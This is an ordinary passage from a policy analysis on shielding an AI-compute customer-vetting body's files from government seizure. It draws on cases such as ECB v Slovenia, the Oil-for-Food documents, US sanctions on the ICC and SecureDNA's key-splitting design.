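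Police who want such a document must first ask the institution to waive its immunity, but if it refuses, they can ask the EU's courts to order access. The court also observed that the Slovenian investigators had not needed the element of surprise, because they had been requesting information for more than a year. In another case, a prosecutor may well argue that a request would give the suspects time to delete evidence.

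A treaty-based vetting body could rely on this reasoning for files in its own branch offices, if the judge followed EU law. Its argument would be weaker for copies at the three data centres, which are businesses that use its services rather than partners in a shared public task. A judge would probably call them third parties. It would be safer for the founding treaty to say that the archives include copies held by contractors and operators than to rely on a court finding a close enough relationship.

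### A remedy after four and a half years

On 17 December 2020, the court ruled that Slovenia had broken EU law by seizing the documents and then by failing to cooperate with the ECB over them. The Commission could return to court to seek financial penalties only if Slovenia did not comply, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment in Case C-316/19 Commission v Slovenia* (2020).

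The police returned the files in early 2021. According to *Bank recovery and resolution* (2022), a statement from Banka Slovenije, the central bank, reviewing them took several months, with investigators and bank staff present. The investigators then made a new request. The bank handed over the papers that contained no ECB data. For the rest, it waited to hear which confidential ECB information the prosecutors needed, so that it could ask the ECB for its opinion. This was close to what the ECB had proposed in July 2016.

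The police had read the files by the time a court ruled, more than four years later, that they should not have looked at them. If the files had included the Singapore company's ownership chart, officials would have known who owned the company throughout those years.

The ECB had the Commission to sue on its behalf and a court whose authority Slovenia could not refuse. A new organisation would have neither unless its founders provided them. The 1946 convention sends disputes between the UN and a member to the International Court of Justice for an opinion that both must accept, but an organisation outside the UN system generally cannot request one. The founders of a vetting body would need to agree on an arbitration panel and give it the power to have disputed files sealed within days. Sealing matters most, because even a ruling that takes two years can protect a file if nobody has opened it.

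### Papers that leave the organisation

Slovenia's argument about third parties failed in Luxembourg, but a similar argument had succeeded in London. The International Tin Council, a treaty organisation that bought and sold tin to steady its price, ran out of money in October 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Metal traders sued one another over the losses, and the Council intervened to stop them from using its papers as evidence. Its headquarters agreement with Britain, and a 1972 British order that put its immunities into domestic law, made its archives as inviolable as an embassy's.

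In *Shearson Lehman Brothers Inc v Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, sided with the Council on the principle. Lord Bridge held that inviolability protects documents from the police and also requires a British court to stop a thief, or someone who gets a document from the thief, from using it as evidence. But the Lords limited this to recipients who knew that nobody had authorised the disclosure. Documents lost their protection if staff with actual or apparent authority released them, or if the Council had sent them to its own member governments.

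A conclusion sent to BIS would thus become the agency's document. BIS could quote it in a licensing decision or pass it to the FBI, and a court could order BIS to produce it. This is tolerable if the conclusion is three lines long and names nobody. The danger is that an official later calls with a question and an analyst emails the ownership chart. The chart has then probably left the body's archives too, because the analyst appeared to have authority to send it. The body should let only one or two named people send anything to a regulator, and tell regulators who they are.

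Later British judges suggested how a sender could keep some control over its documents. *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State* (2018), a UK Supreme Court case about the Chagos Islands, depended partly on an American embassy cable that WikiLeaks had published. Lord Mance held that the cable had not been shown to be part of the London embassy's archive, because the embassy had sent it to Washington and elsewhere without any known limit on its use. According to the court's press summary, Lord Sumption said the test was control, which a sender can keep through the terms on which it transmits a document. A vetting body could therefore send each conclusion on written terms that forbid copying and let it recall the document. It is uncertain whether this would work, because Lord Sumption was discussing offices of a single government and American judges do not have to follow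 him.

The judges also decided that wide publication can destroy a document's inviolability even if someone wrongly took it from the archive. If a hacker posted a vetting body's customer files online, including passports, the files could therefore lose their legal protection.

Immunity would not protect the copies that customers keep. The Singapore company, for example, keeps its share certificates and the original passports, and a court in Singapore can order it to produce them. Immunity would matter most for the analysts' notes and the combined record of orders, which exist only in the body's files.

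### The investigator who took 16,000 pages

An insider can also take the files. From 1996 to 2003 the UN ran a $64 billion programme that let Iraq sell oil to pay for food and medicine, and Saddam Hussein's government took kickbacks from the companies involved. The UN set up an inquiry under Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Robert Parton, a former FBI agent and one of the inquiry's senior investigators, resigned in April 2005 and took thousands of pages with him. He reportedly resigned because he thought the inquiry was ignoring evidence against Secretary-General Kofi Annan.

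The House International Relations Committee subpoenaed Parton, and he delivered at least half a dozen boxes, The Washington Times (2005) reported. His lawyer said the committee had told him not to inform the UN until he had complied. Two other congressional committees then sent their own subpoenas.

The UN regarded Parton as an expert on mission, a category of temporary staff that the 1946 convention protects from legal process, and the United States had been a party to that convention since 1970. He therefore had strong legal grounds to refuse a subpoena, but such immunity is of little use to the organisation if the person subpoenaed is willing to comply.

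The UN sued Parton in Washington for breaking his confidentiality agreement. The judge issued a restraining order barring him from disclosing anything more, but it did not apply to members of Congress and their staff acting officially. The UN did not know what he had taken. The judge let the UN inspect and copy the material because it said it might have to warn confidential informants in "a highly volatile part of the world", according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Granting the Plaintiff's Emergency Motion* (2005). By June the judge had renewed the restraining order four times, according to JURIST's *Judge extends TRO on release of taken Oil-for-Food inquiry documents* (2005).

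The dispute ended in a deal that September. Associated Press' *Deal Reached on Oil-For-Food Documents* (2005) reports that Parton agreed to give interviews to all three committees, the UN agreed to drop its claim against him, and the House committee agreed to return the 16,000 pages, but only after it had finished its inquiries and published its reports. No court ruled on whether Congress had violated the UN's archives.

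A vetting body would face the same problem if an analyst came to believe that it was shielding Chinese customers. It could hardly count on winning against Congress in court. The rule that nobody can open a complete file alone would protect the files better than litigation, and it also guards against pressure on staff with relatives in China.

### Immunity by presidential order

The UN has its own convention, but many international organisations in the United States rely on a general statute, the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945. It gives them the same immunity from suit that foreign governments have. In 1945 that immunity was almost complete. American law later began to let people sue foreign governments over commercial activities, and it was unclear whether international organisations had lost their immunity to the same extent.

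A group of Indian fishermen and farmers sued the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to private companies, over pollution from a coal-fired power station it had helped to finance in Gujarat. In *Jam et al. v. International Finance Corp* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled for them by seven to one, holding that international organisations get only the immunity that foreign governments have today. Perkins and Pei (2019), in *Jam v. International Finance Corp*, describe this as reversing decades of precedent. The plaintiffs eventually lost because lower courts found that their case was essentially about conduct in India.

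A body that charges data centres for vetting their customers looks commercial, so a company that lost an order for chips in Virginia because of a mistaken conclusion might be able to sue it in an American court. Charging fees should not by itself expose the files, because the ruling concerned lawsuits and the 1945 Act protects archives in a separate clause that the justices did not address. But a body that wanted to defend its conclusion at trial might have to show the court the ownership chart. The justices noted that an organisation's charter can grant more immunity than the Act does. The founders should write that broader immunity into the charter and fund the body with contributions from member states instead of fees.

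A more basic weakness is that the Act protects only organisations in which the United States takes part and which the president has designated by executive order. US Congress' *P.L. 79–291* (1945) lets the president limit or withdraw particular immunities, or revoke the whole designation because an organisation has abused them or "for any other reason". For example, Ronald Reagan designated Interpol, which passes information between the world's police forces, in 1983, but did not protect its property and archives from search. Barack Obama granted that protection in December 2009.

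Two events in January 2026 show how quickly an international body's standing with the US government can change. On 7 January the State Department announced that the United States was leaving 66 international organisations (Karsu, 2026, *United States Announces Withdrawal from 66 International Organizations*). Nine days later President Trump gave immunities to the Board of Peace, a new body that he chairs, by an order published in the Federal Register (*Designating the Board of Peace as a Public International Organization*, 2026). If a vetting body had no protection beyond the 1945 Act, the US government, which is the government most likely to want its files, could remove that protection whenever it chose. A treaty that the Senate had approved would be harder to escape, although a president might still withdraw from it.

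### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

Two states can protect a set of files by agreement, without founding an organisation. Estonia keeps most of its public records only in digital form, and it suffered large cyberattacks in 2007 during a dispute with Russia. It wanted copies of its most important databases, such as the land and population registers, kept where an invader could not reach them. In June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to store them in a government data centre there.

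People call the result a data embassy. The Vienna Convention of 1961 protects diplomatic missions, but it was doubtful whether a room of servers with no diplomats would count as one, so Estonia and Luxembourg spelled out the protection themselves. Luxembourg may not search or seize the servers, and its officials need Estonia's permission to enter. Monaco made a similar arrangement with Luxembourg in 2021. In 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let some data centres on its territory operate under a foreign country's law.

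The agreement protects Estonia's data from Luxembourg's government but not from Estonia's own. If Ireland arranged a data embassy in Luxembourg for the vetting non-profit's files, the Luxembourg police could not access the server, but an Irish court could still order the directors in Dublin to produce what was on it. Ireland might also have to declare the files its own official records for the agreement to cover them, which would give its ministries a stronger claim to read them. The United States would not be bound by a treaty between two other countries, so an American subpoena to the non-profit's staff would have the same force as before.

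The arrangement is still useful when a custodian keeps its server in another country. The non-profit needs a server near Johor for its analysts there to work quickly, and an agreement between Ireland and Malaysia could stop Malaysian police from seizing it. Such an agreement is much easier to negotiate than one that creates an international organisation.

### What a compute regulator would need

Researchers who propose an international regulator for compute have written mostly about what it should check, and seldom about where to base it or who could demand its files. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose combining limits built into chips with a global chip registry, know-your-customer checks and export controls, so that governments could halt AI training above a set amount of computation. They do not assume that the political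 will for this exists. They offer as models the regimes for nuclear and chemical weapons and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which some 40 countries coordinate their export controls.

These models differ in the protection they would give a customer file. The International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague both have founding treaties, legal personality and agreements with their host countries. Wassenaar rests on a political understanding rather than a treaty, so a regulator built the same way would have no treaty immunity. The chemical weapons body is the closest fit for vetting, because it inspects private companies and learns their trade secrets. Its treaty has an annex on confidentiality, which sets rules on which staff may see which information and provides for a commission to settle disputes over leaks.

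Treaty organisations take years to create. President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957. The chemical weapons treaty took more than a decade to negotiate and another four years after signing to enter into force. The compute rule of November 2026 needed only an agency's signature. In the US, a treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or, if the president chose, an act of both houses of Congress. Ireland and Malaysia would also have to join, because two of the data centres are there, and each would probably need a domestic law. The treaty would need its own privacy rules too, because without them the Dublin data centre would struggle to send the body a copy of a customer's passport.

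The United States has the least reason to sign. BIS wants the checks so that it can enforce an American rule, and a treaty would bar it from seeing the evidence behind a conclusion it doubted. Washington might sign in exchange for something it cannot get alone, most obviously access to ownership records in China. A researcher for a private firm risks arrest there, whereas an official of an organisation that China had joined would have immunity and a right to ask for the records. But Beijing is very unlikely to help enforce a list of restricted countries that includes China. It might accept a threshold that applied to every country's developers, which is closer to what Al Ramiah and colleagues propose than to the November rule.

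Governments that want to move faster could put the vetting body inside an organisation that already has immunity. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the world's rules against money laundering, has no founding treaty, and its secretariat works from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in Paris. The OECD's existing agreements with France and its other members, including the United States and Ireland, could protect a vetting unit there. Malaysia and China are not members, so protecting the files of the customers in Johor would still require a separate agreement.

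## Pressure without a court order: UN weapons inspectors and the International Criminal Court

Treaty immunity can keep a member state's police and courts away from an organisation's files. It does not stop a government from lending the organisation an analyst who reports home, or from scaring off the bank it uses to pay its staff. The United States used UN weapons inspectors to eavesdrop on Iraq in the 1990s, and its sanctions are now disrupting the International Criminal Court in The Hague, and it did not need a court order against the organisation in either case.

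### Inspectors on loan in Iraq

The Security Council set up the UN Special Commission, or UNSCOM, in 1991, after the Gulf War, to verify that Iraq was giving up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had few inspectors of its own. More than 40 countries were helping it, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999), and they lent it experts, laboratories and equipment, including an American U-2 spy plane. Some inspectors stayed on their own governments' payrolls, according to a Boston Globe article quoted by the media watchdog FAIR.

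Iraq hid weapons material, and UNSCOM came to believe that the units hiding it also guarded Saddam Hussein. The inspectors wanted to listen to those units' radio traffic, which would also be useful to anyone planning to bomb or overthrow him. Lippman and Gellman (1999) report in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that inspectors carried ordinary commercial receivers into Iraq in 1996 and 1997. The recordings went by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis. Vest and Madsen (1999) write that the US government had taken over UNSCOM's intelligence work by spring 1998, largely to gather information for future air strikes.

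UNSCOM knew about the receivers but apparently not about a second operation, which The Washington Post revealed in March 1999. American technicians who installed and ran equipment for UNSCOM had hidden antennas in it to intercept microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the aim was to collect information unrelated to banned weapons.

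American officials admitted part of this. In January 1999 they acknowledged receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a by-product of the inspections, as Lippman and Goshko (1999) reported in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*. In March a White House spokesman confirmed that the United States had gathered intelligence and said all of it was meant to support UNSCOM, but he would not say whether UNSCOM had known, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, had already denied that his team had helped anyone spy. He may have believed this, at least about the hidden antennas, but that would mean he did not know what his own equipment was doing, which would make his assurances less reliable.

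UNSCOM's inspectors left Baghdad in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, and the newspaper stories appeared three weeks later. Vest and Madsen argue that the stories ended UNSCOM, which is too simple because the inspectors had already left. But the stories did make it much harder to send the same organisation back. Iraq had called the inspectors spies for years and could now quote American officials in support. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose inspectors worked for the UN. Its head, Hans Blix, welcomed tips from governments but did not want to give them information in return. Iraq did not let his inspectors in until November 2002.

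A new vetting body would also be tempted to borrow staff. BIS employs people who know how smugglers disguise a company's owners, and it might lend two of them for free. An intelligence agency might offer to look up shell companies in its own database. But an analyst who asks the agency who owns a certain Cayman company reveals that the company wants chips. The body would do better to pay for its own access to company registers and to accept tips from governments without replying to them.

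### Trade secrets at the chemical weapons organisation

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors see production figures and processes at ordinary chemical plants, has a better record.

The treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, published by OPCW, requires a classification system with uniform criteria. The levels are restricted, protected and highly protected. States may classify the information they submit, and the level determines how carefully everyone must handle it, according to a supplement from OPCW (2008). Staff may see only what they need for their work. The organisation must notify a country at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities there. Employees sign a secrecy agreement that binds them for five years after they leave.

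The annex lets the organisation release classified information only as far as the treaty's work requires, under procedures that the member states have revised (OPCW, 2017). The director-general must investigate any signs of a leak and can discipline staff. In a serious case, the director-general can also waive their immunity so that a national court can try them.

A separate commission, with members nominated by states, handles confidentiality disputes between a state and the OPCW. In a report published by the OPCW, the commission recommended that the Permanent Court of Arbitration act as its registry. It thought that using the OPCW's own legal office could look like a conflict of interest when the OPCW was a party.

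These rules protect governments better than companies. Under the annex, the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff, and a chemical company with a complaint would need its government to take up the case. A treaty for a vetting body should let the Singapore company bring a complaint itself and claim compensation. The member states last revised the commission's operating procedures in November 2022, according to OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission*, but the commission is not publicly known to have decided any dispute. This could mean leaks are rare, or companies and governments prefer to complain in private.

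The best-known breach at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) came in 2019, when internal papers about a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria, reached the press and WikiLeaks. It did not involve trade secrets. An inquiry the next year blamed two former inspectors. Outsiders have also targeted the OPCW. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside its headquarters with equipment for breaking into its Wi-Fi network, and the Netherlands expelled them.

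A government can also get the person in charge removed. In 2002 the United States, which paid about a fifth of the OPCW's budget, campaigned to dismiss its first director-general, José Bustani. The United States blamed his management. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the organisation, which could have weakened the case for war. Member states voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful in 2003, after he had left. A government that could choose a vetting body's next director might be able to get the body's files without a subpoena.

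### Iran's accusations against the nuclear inspectors

In June 2025 Iran accused the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects its nuclear sites, of giving Israel the names of nuclear scientists whom assassins later killed. Iranian news outlets reported the claim on 12 June. Israel began bombing Iran the next day and killed more scientists. The evidence for the claim was a collection of documents that Iran said its intelligence service had taken from Israel. Iranian media published extracts, but no independent expert is known to have authenticated them.

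Iran also said that a critical report from the agency in May had given Israel a pretext for the attack. The agency's director-general, Rafael Grossi, stood by the report and denied that it had provided cover for military action. The agency is not publicly known to have investigated the alleged leak of names. Days before the accusation, Grossi had complained that Iran had obtained the agency's confidential documents.

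Israel could have learned the names without the agency. Iranian scientists publish papers, UN sanctions lists had named several, and in 2018 Israeli agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran. But an inspectorate can almost never prove that nobody on its staff passed on a name. On 2 July 2025 a law suspending Iran's cooperation with the agency took effect, and the inspectors left two days later. Iran probably suspended cooperation mainly because of the bombing, although the accusation made the suspension easier to defend at home.

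An access log held by an outside auditor would help a vetting body answer a similar accusation, but it would not catch an analyst who had good reason to open the Singapore company's file and remembered a name.

### Sanctions on the court's officials

The International Criminal Court tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. It has 125 member states, not including the United States. In November 2024 the court's judges issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The following February, President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on the court's officials. Such sanctions freeze an official's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with that official.

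According to Brussels Signal (2025), the US government sanctioned the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, that month, four judges in June, and two more judges and two prosecutors in August. It sanctioned another two judges in December. In August 2026 it sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, and a senior trial lawyer, according to *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence* (2026). By then it had sanctioned nine of the court's 18 judges and four other officials, according to Duval's *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump* (2026).

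Accounts differ on how Khan lost his Microsoft email in 2025. *The International Criminal Court is ditching Microsoft software*, a forum post, quotes both sides. The Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's address and that he had moved to Proton, the Swiss email company. Microsoft told Politico that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection, and it denied cutting off the court as a whole. The two sides disagree about whether Microsoft acted alone, and neither has published enough to settle it. Even if the court took part in the decision, it did so because of American sanctions, not a judge's order.

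The sanctions also affected banking and staff. The same forum post quotes the Associated Press as saying that banks had blocked Khan's accounts in Britain, his home country. The AP also reported that six senior officials had left because of fears about sanctions, and that American employees had been warned they could face arrest if they went home. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told Le Monde that American companies had closed his accounts, and that even some banks outside the United States had closed the accounts of people on the sanctions list.

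By September 2026 the court had paid staff months in advance and made emergency arrangements for banking and health insurance, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). The court still needed banks that were willing to move its money, although it was not short of funds. The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Committee on Budget and Finance* (2026) shows that members had paid about 94 per cent of their contributions by the end of April and that the court's general fund held €118.4 million.

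The people who supply the court with evidence also grew cautious. *Human rights orgs cut ties with ICC under US sanctions pressure* (Comiteau, 2026) describes a survey of 100 non-profit organisations by Dutch and German journalists, which found that at least 20 had ended or considerably reduced their cooperation with the court. A vetting body would be similarly exposed because it relies on lawyers, company registries and document checkers in many countries, and any of them might stop responding to it.

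### Leaving Microsoft

In late 2025 the court said it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package. Zendis, a German state-owned organisation, develops openDesk, according to Digital Watch's *ICC to replace Microsoft Office with European open-source platform*. Open Source For You's *International Criminal Court Drops Microsoft 365 For Open Source openDesk Platform* (2025) links the decision to the loss of Khan's account. Osvaldo Zavala Giler, who was responsible for the court's IT, said the court had to reduce its dependence even if this was "expensive, inefficient and inconvenient in the short term", Brussels Signal reported. The court was using openDesk by September 2026.

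European suppliers were vulnerable too. That month ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the court, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026). The Russian trade report attributes such departures to fear of American sanctions. European cloud ownership rules would not have prevented this, because Washington might act against a supplier regardless of who owned it. The court's budget committee had advised in June that the prosecutors' technology fund, with €40.27 million in pledges, should examine how far its projects depended on particular suppliers and jurisdictions.

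### From officials to the whole court

On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the court itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was to cut off the court's resources, "crippling its ability to operate", according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). Quell (2026), in *‘Piece by piece’*, reports that the measures bar the court from using American financial services, technology companies or dollars.

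The US Treasury also issued four licences that allow some dealings to continue. Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026) lists their titles, which cover certain transactions with the court, telecommunications and business software, pensions, and detainees. The licence for the court's general operations lasts 180 days, until 7 April 2027. According to Xinhua, the State Department said this period would give member countries time to show "meaningful progress" on American concerns. The licence therefore also sets a deadline for those countries, and the United States can extend it, narrow it or let it lapse depending on what they offer.

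A legal challenge is possible but slow. Three of the court's judges were already suing the US government for sanctioning them individually when it sanctioned the whole court, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*.

### What a friendly host could do

The Netherlands did not ask the International Criminal Court for its files or try to close it. The Dutch government had prepared for the US sanctions for weeks and joined seven other governments, including Japan and Britain, in opposing them. It is also testing a replacement for Microsoft software, but *US sanctions force The Netherlands off Microsoft* (Haslam, 2026) reports that the first release is not due until the end of 2027. The court's members moved their annual meeting from New York to The Hague because sanctions on court officials and American visa restrictions would have kept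 some participants away, according to the court's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026).

The main argument in Europe is about the EU's blocking statute, which forbids compliance with listed foreign sanctions and lets those who suffer losses from them claim damages. The statute failed to stop SWIFT from suspending Iranian banks in 2018. Duval notes that the European Commission could add the American measures to the list without a positive vote in the Council or Parliament. He argues that the statute would work better this time, because a company that supplies the court with meals or electricity has much less business to lose in the United States than a bank that traded with Iran.

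Duval is probably right about caterers, but the court also needs banks, insurers and technology companies, many of which depend on access to dollars or American customers. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) warns that such companies risk secondary sanctions, which are American penalties on foreigners who deal with a sanctioned organisation. The coalition wants the EU to activate the statute immediately, and Reboul's *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026) calls for activation before the 180-day licence expires. The Dutch foreign minister has called the statute the "nuclear option". In November the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, described it as a last resort, and the Commission gave no date for using it, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026).

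On 7 December the member states unanimously agreed to form a contact group of up to 11 countries, including the Netherlands, to seek an end to the sanctions. The group cannot make decisions for the whole membership. The Express Tribune's *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions* (2026) reports that the states did not adopt American demands to limit the court's power to investigate political and military leaders. The sanctions have therefore not changed the court's founding treaty, but half its judges are under sanctions and it has four months to find replacements for any services it may lose in April.

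The United States wants the court to stop certain investigations. It is not publicly known to have used the sanctions to obtain evidence from the court's files, but it could use the same tools to obtain a vetting body's files, for example by offering to renew a licence once American officials had seen an ownership chart.

### Staff, money and suppliers for a vetting body

A treaty-based vetting body should employ its own analysts rather than borrow them from BIS or any other government agency. It could hire Americans, but they might have to resign if the United States sanctioned the body, because American citizens cannot legally provide services to a sanctioned organisation, so no American should be the only person who can run the database or restore a backup. Dismissing the director should require a large majority of member states, and an independent tribunal should be able to suspend the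 dismissal until it has heard an appeal.

The host government can help keep out spies. In 2022 Dutch intelligence stopped a Russian officer with a false Brazilian identity from starting an internship at the International Criminal Court. But if the host vets every candidate, it can also influence who sees the files. The body could let the host warn it about a candidate but make the final decision itself.

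Member states' contributions would have to fund a reserve as well as ordinary running costs. Suppose the body spends €8 million a year, no state may pay more than 15 per cent of that, and the body keeps a year's spending in reserve. The largest contributor would pay at most €1.2 million a year, so the reserve could replace its share for more than six years. The body should keep the reserve in euros or another currency that does not depend on American banks, and in accounts at the central banks of at least two member states. Central banks have less reason than commercial banks to fear losing American customers. The headquarters agreement could oblige the host's central bank to pay salaries if commercial banks refuse.

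When choosing suppliers, the body should check both who owns them and how much business they do in the United States. A university computing centre might be a safer host than a larger European cloud company with customers in New York. Once a year, the body should practise moving to a second supplier. The host government could also promise to provide servers and health insurance within days if a supplier left, as long as only the body held the encryption keys.

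These preparations would keep the body running, but they would not guarantee it any work. The International Criminal Court can hold a trial without American approval, whereas a data centre pays for vetting largely because BIS accepts the result. If the United States sanctioned the body, the Virginia operator would have to stop paying it, and the operators in Dublin and Johor would fear losing their chip licences. BIS could do nearly as much damage by announcing that it no longer relied on the body's conclusions, and a treaty that the United States had not joined could not prevent that.

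## Splitting custody between countries: the SecureDNA screening system

Wherever the vetting body is based, the host government can try to make its directors open a file. The choice of country would matter less if nobody there could open a file without help from abroad. To do this, the body could encrypt its files and have organisations in several countries each hold part of the key. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation that screens orders for synthetic DNA, has built a system that relies on a divided key.

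### Checking an order without seeing it

Laboratories buy custom DNA from specialist manufacturers, and a customer could use the same service to order parts of a dangerous virus. A manufacturer can screen orders against a list of hazards, but many customers regard their sequences as trade secrets, and a published list would show attackers what to avoid. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, describe how SecureDNA compares the two without revealing either:

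1. The manufacturer's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces, some only 30 letters long.
2. It turns each piece into a number with a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse. It then disguises the number by raising it to a random power, β, which it keeps secret.
3. It sends the disguised number to several key servers. Each raises it to a power based on its own share of the key, k, and returns the result.
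4. The software multiplies the results together, which has the same effect as applying the whole key. It then removes the disguise by raising the product to the power 1/β.
5. It sends this final number to a database of hazards that have been through the same process. If the number matches one of them, the manufacturer refuses the order.

If M is the hash of a piece, the number goes from M to M^β, then to M^(βk), and finally to M^k. The key servers receive only disguised numbers, and the database receives only results that mean nothing without the key. The key is necessary because the pieces are so short that, without it, anyone could hash every likely sequence and look for matches.

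The team tested the system on about 67 million letters of DNA from manufacturers in the United States, Europe and China. It rejected about 0.4 per cent of the genes, and all of those rejected were closely related to a listed hazard. The prototype's servers cost about $8,000 a year, which a small non-profit could afford.

A data centre could check a customer's shareholders in the same way, against a list of companies already known to have a parent in a restricted country. SecureDNA handles mutated genes by adding likely variants to its list, and the list of companies could similarly include likely variant spellings of each name. However, a newly registered Cayman Islands company would not be on any list, so analysts would still have to read ownership charts and the body would still have files to protect.

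### How a key is divided

SecureDNA splits its key using a method that Adi Shamir, one of the system's designers, published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. Whoever sets up the system picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and writes the formula 7 + 2x + 3x². The first holder gets the formula's value at x = 1, which is 12. The others get the values at 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 23, 40, 63 and 92.

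Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work out its value at x = 0, which is the key. The first three holders would calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Two holders cannot do this because many curves pass through their two points. Real systems use enormous numbers and keep only the remainders after dividing by a large prime, so two shares reveal nothing about the key.

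If any t of n shares can open a file, a government must get shares from t holders to read it, and the body can lose n − t holders and still read it. In this example, a government needs shares from three holders, and the body can lose two. The government also needs the encrypted file, which the body can keep somewhere else.

The holders never have to assemble the key. Each SecureDNA server applies its own share, and holders can decrypt a file the same way. The design also replaces the shares from time to time, so a thief cannot combine shares stolen before a replacement with shares stolen after it.

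### Who runs the key servers

Neither the designers' paper nor an independent security review names the operators of SecureDNA's key servers or the countries they are in. Baum and colleagues refer to machines "operated by SecureDNA", and their prototype ran three key servers on Amazon's cloud. SecureDNA is therefore good evidence that the cryptography works, but not that the system can keep a government out. If the foundation controls every server, the Swiss authorities need to pressure only one organisation. In the prototype, an American order to Amazon might have reached all three key shares.

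*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) found that the system protected the secrecy of orders well. But in the version the reviewers examined, the key was generated centrally and then divided, although under the final design it should never exist in one place. The foundation also had not yet built a way to replace shares of the key. It told the reviewers that a future update would fix the central generation, and that it could generate a new key instead of replacing shares.

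The foundation also releases the software and issues the certificates that the system's parts use to authenticate each other. A government with power over the foundation could order it to keep a copy of the next key. A vetting body should have the holders generate their shares together, so that no copy of the whole key ever exists.

### Five holders, three shares

Suppose the non-profit is in Dublin and divides its key among five holders, any three of which can open a file.

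| Holder | Can the United States reach its share? |
|---|---|
| American firm | Yes, directly |
| Irish subsidiary of an American company | Yes, through the parent |
| German firm | Not without German help |
| Swiss firm | Only if an American supplier can read the share |
| Brazilian firm | Not without Brazilian help |

The United States can obtain two of the five shares, but opening the files takes three. One of the two is held on American soil, and the other is the Irish share, which the United States can obtain under its test of possession, custody or control. If the Swiss firm rents its servers from an American cloud company that can read its share, the United States may obtain that share too and open every file. The Swiss firm can prevent this by keeping its share on its own hardware.

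The count can also change without any share moving. An American company might buy the German firm, or the firm might open an office in New York, where a judge might apply the same reasoning as in the OVHcloud case. Holders should have to report changes in their owners, suppliers and foreign offices, and the non-profit should be ready to replace a holder and issue new shares to the rest.

Raising the threshold to four would make the files harder to open but easier to lock. The United States could lock them by ordering its two holders to stop cooperating, because the remaining three could not open anything. With n holders and a threshold of t, a government that can reach c holders can neither open nor lock the files if c is less than t and no more than n − t. This is possible only if n is at least 2c + 1, so five holders are just enough against a government that can reach two. If the non-profit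 has doubts about the Swiss firm, it needs seven holders and a threshold of four, and both new holders must be beyond American reach.

### Reading a file and asking for one

Someone has to read a passport to check it, so splitting the key protects stored files but not a file an analyst has open. An Irish court could also order the directors to request a stored file from the key holders, as they would in an ordinary licensing dispute. If the key holders grant every request automatically, the directors effectively control the files, and splitting the key does not stop the host government from getting them.

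The holders therefore need their own right to refuse. They could, for example, agree to open a file only with the customer's digitally signed consent, which an Irish court would find it hard to force a company in Singapore to give. But then the non-profit could not reopen the file of a customer it suspected of lying.

The United States could also ask for help under its legal assistance treaties with Germany, Switzerland and Brazil. In the example, it needs only one of them to agree, and in a serious smuggling case one probably would. The split would still give customers more protection than they have when a grand jury subpoenas a single custodian, because a second government would have to examine the request.

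A holder in China would be much less likely to cooperate with an American request, and Beijing could learn nothing from one share. BIS might still object. SecureDNA's designers included researchers in both China and the United States, and the project took no government money to stay neutral, but it was not screening orders for either country's government.

### Britain's order to Apple

A government that cannot get the keys can order the custodian to change its system. Britain gave Apple such an order in January 2025 over Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys for iCloud backups, photos and other files on users' own devices. Apple cannot read those files, even if a court tells it to.

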